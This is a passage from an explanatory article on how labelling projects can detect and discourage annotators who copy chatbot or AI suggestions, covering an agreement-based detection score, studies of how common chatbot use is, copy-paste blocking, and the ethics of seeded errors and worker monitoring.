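Suppose that, among the items the chatbot labels "true", other annotators also answer "true" 80% of the time. Someone who copies the chatbot answers "true" to all of these items. She agrees with the others 80% of the time, whether her answer is compared with theirs on the same item or on another of these items, so her score, the difference between the two rates, is 0. Someone who uses her own judgement also answers "true" 80% of the time, but recognises some of the same exceptions as the others. She might agree with them 80% of the time on the same item and only 68% of the time across different items, for a score of 12 points. The score therefore measures agreement that the chatbot's label can't explain.

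The researchers replaced some of the people in real datasets with simulated copiers. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the method separated genuine annotators from simulated copiers with an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for the best existing methods. Its advantage was much smaller on labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments. It worked less reliably when the copier and the project used different models, and some genuine annotators scored below the average copier. The experiments have also not yet shown that the method works on people who really copied.

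The same calculation should help to find annotators who copy the project's own AI suggestions, because those suggestions are known. But if the AI is right 97% of the time, careful annotators will have few of its errors to agree on and will also score close to zero.

#### Discouraging chatbot use

Prevention may be easier than detection. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used chatbots for a summarising task, and that asking them not to and making it harder, such as by blocking copy and paste, cut this by about half. Xu and Malkin found no suspected use among 50 people on Prolific they had asked to avoid AI. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell, but 29.4% of responses were low quality, including "yes" or "no" answers to questions that needed a written response.

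Workers also have little financial reason to obey a ban on AI. In studies that expressly prohibited AI, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions for which the researchers running the study had decided whether to pay. Those researchers approved and paid for all 60. Since a few people account for most of the AI use, checking a worker's record over many tasks should catch more of it than checking each submission separately.

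### Deceiving annotators fairly

Seeded errors and opposite suggestions both involve telling annotators something false about the AI. Research participants usually consent to take part and can leave, but an annotator whose income depends on the project is less free to refuse and could lose work if she fails a test.

Telling annotators in advance that some suggestions will be wrong on purpose makes the deception much milder, since they agree to the test without knowing which items are part of it. The warning may make them more careful, which would make the test a less accurate measure of how they behaved before. That is acceptable if careful annotators matter more to the project than an exact measurement. Dong and colleagues gave only the general warning that the AI could be wrong. Reusing an AI's past mistakes is a little more honest than inventing new ones, but annotators should still know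 that the project has selected those mistakes.

The wrong suggestions can also do harm outside the test. Someone who reads a persuasive false claim about a medicine may remember it, so the project should explain the correct answers soon after the test. It should not alter suggestions in work where a wrong label could affect a patient or anyone else before the project corrects it.

Monitoring raises similar questions even without deception. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record their typing, clicks and mouse movements, and paid everyone, including those they suspected of using a chatbot. A labelling project could follow the same rule for its tests. An annotator who misses many seeded errors should be able to see the items and explain her answers before anyone cuts her pay or stops giving her work. If many annotators miss the same errors, the cause may be the guidelines, the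 time allowed or the way the AI's label is displayed.
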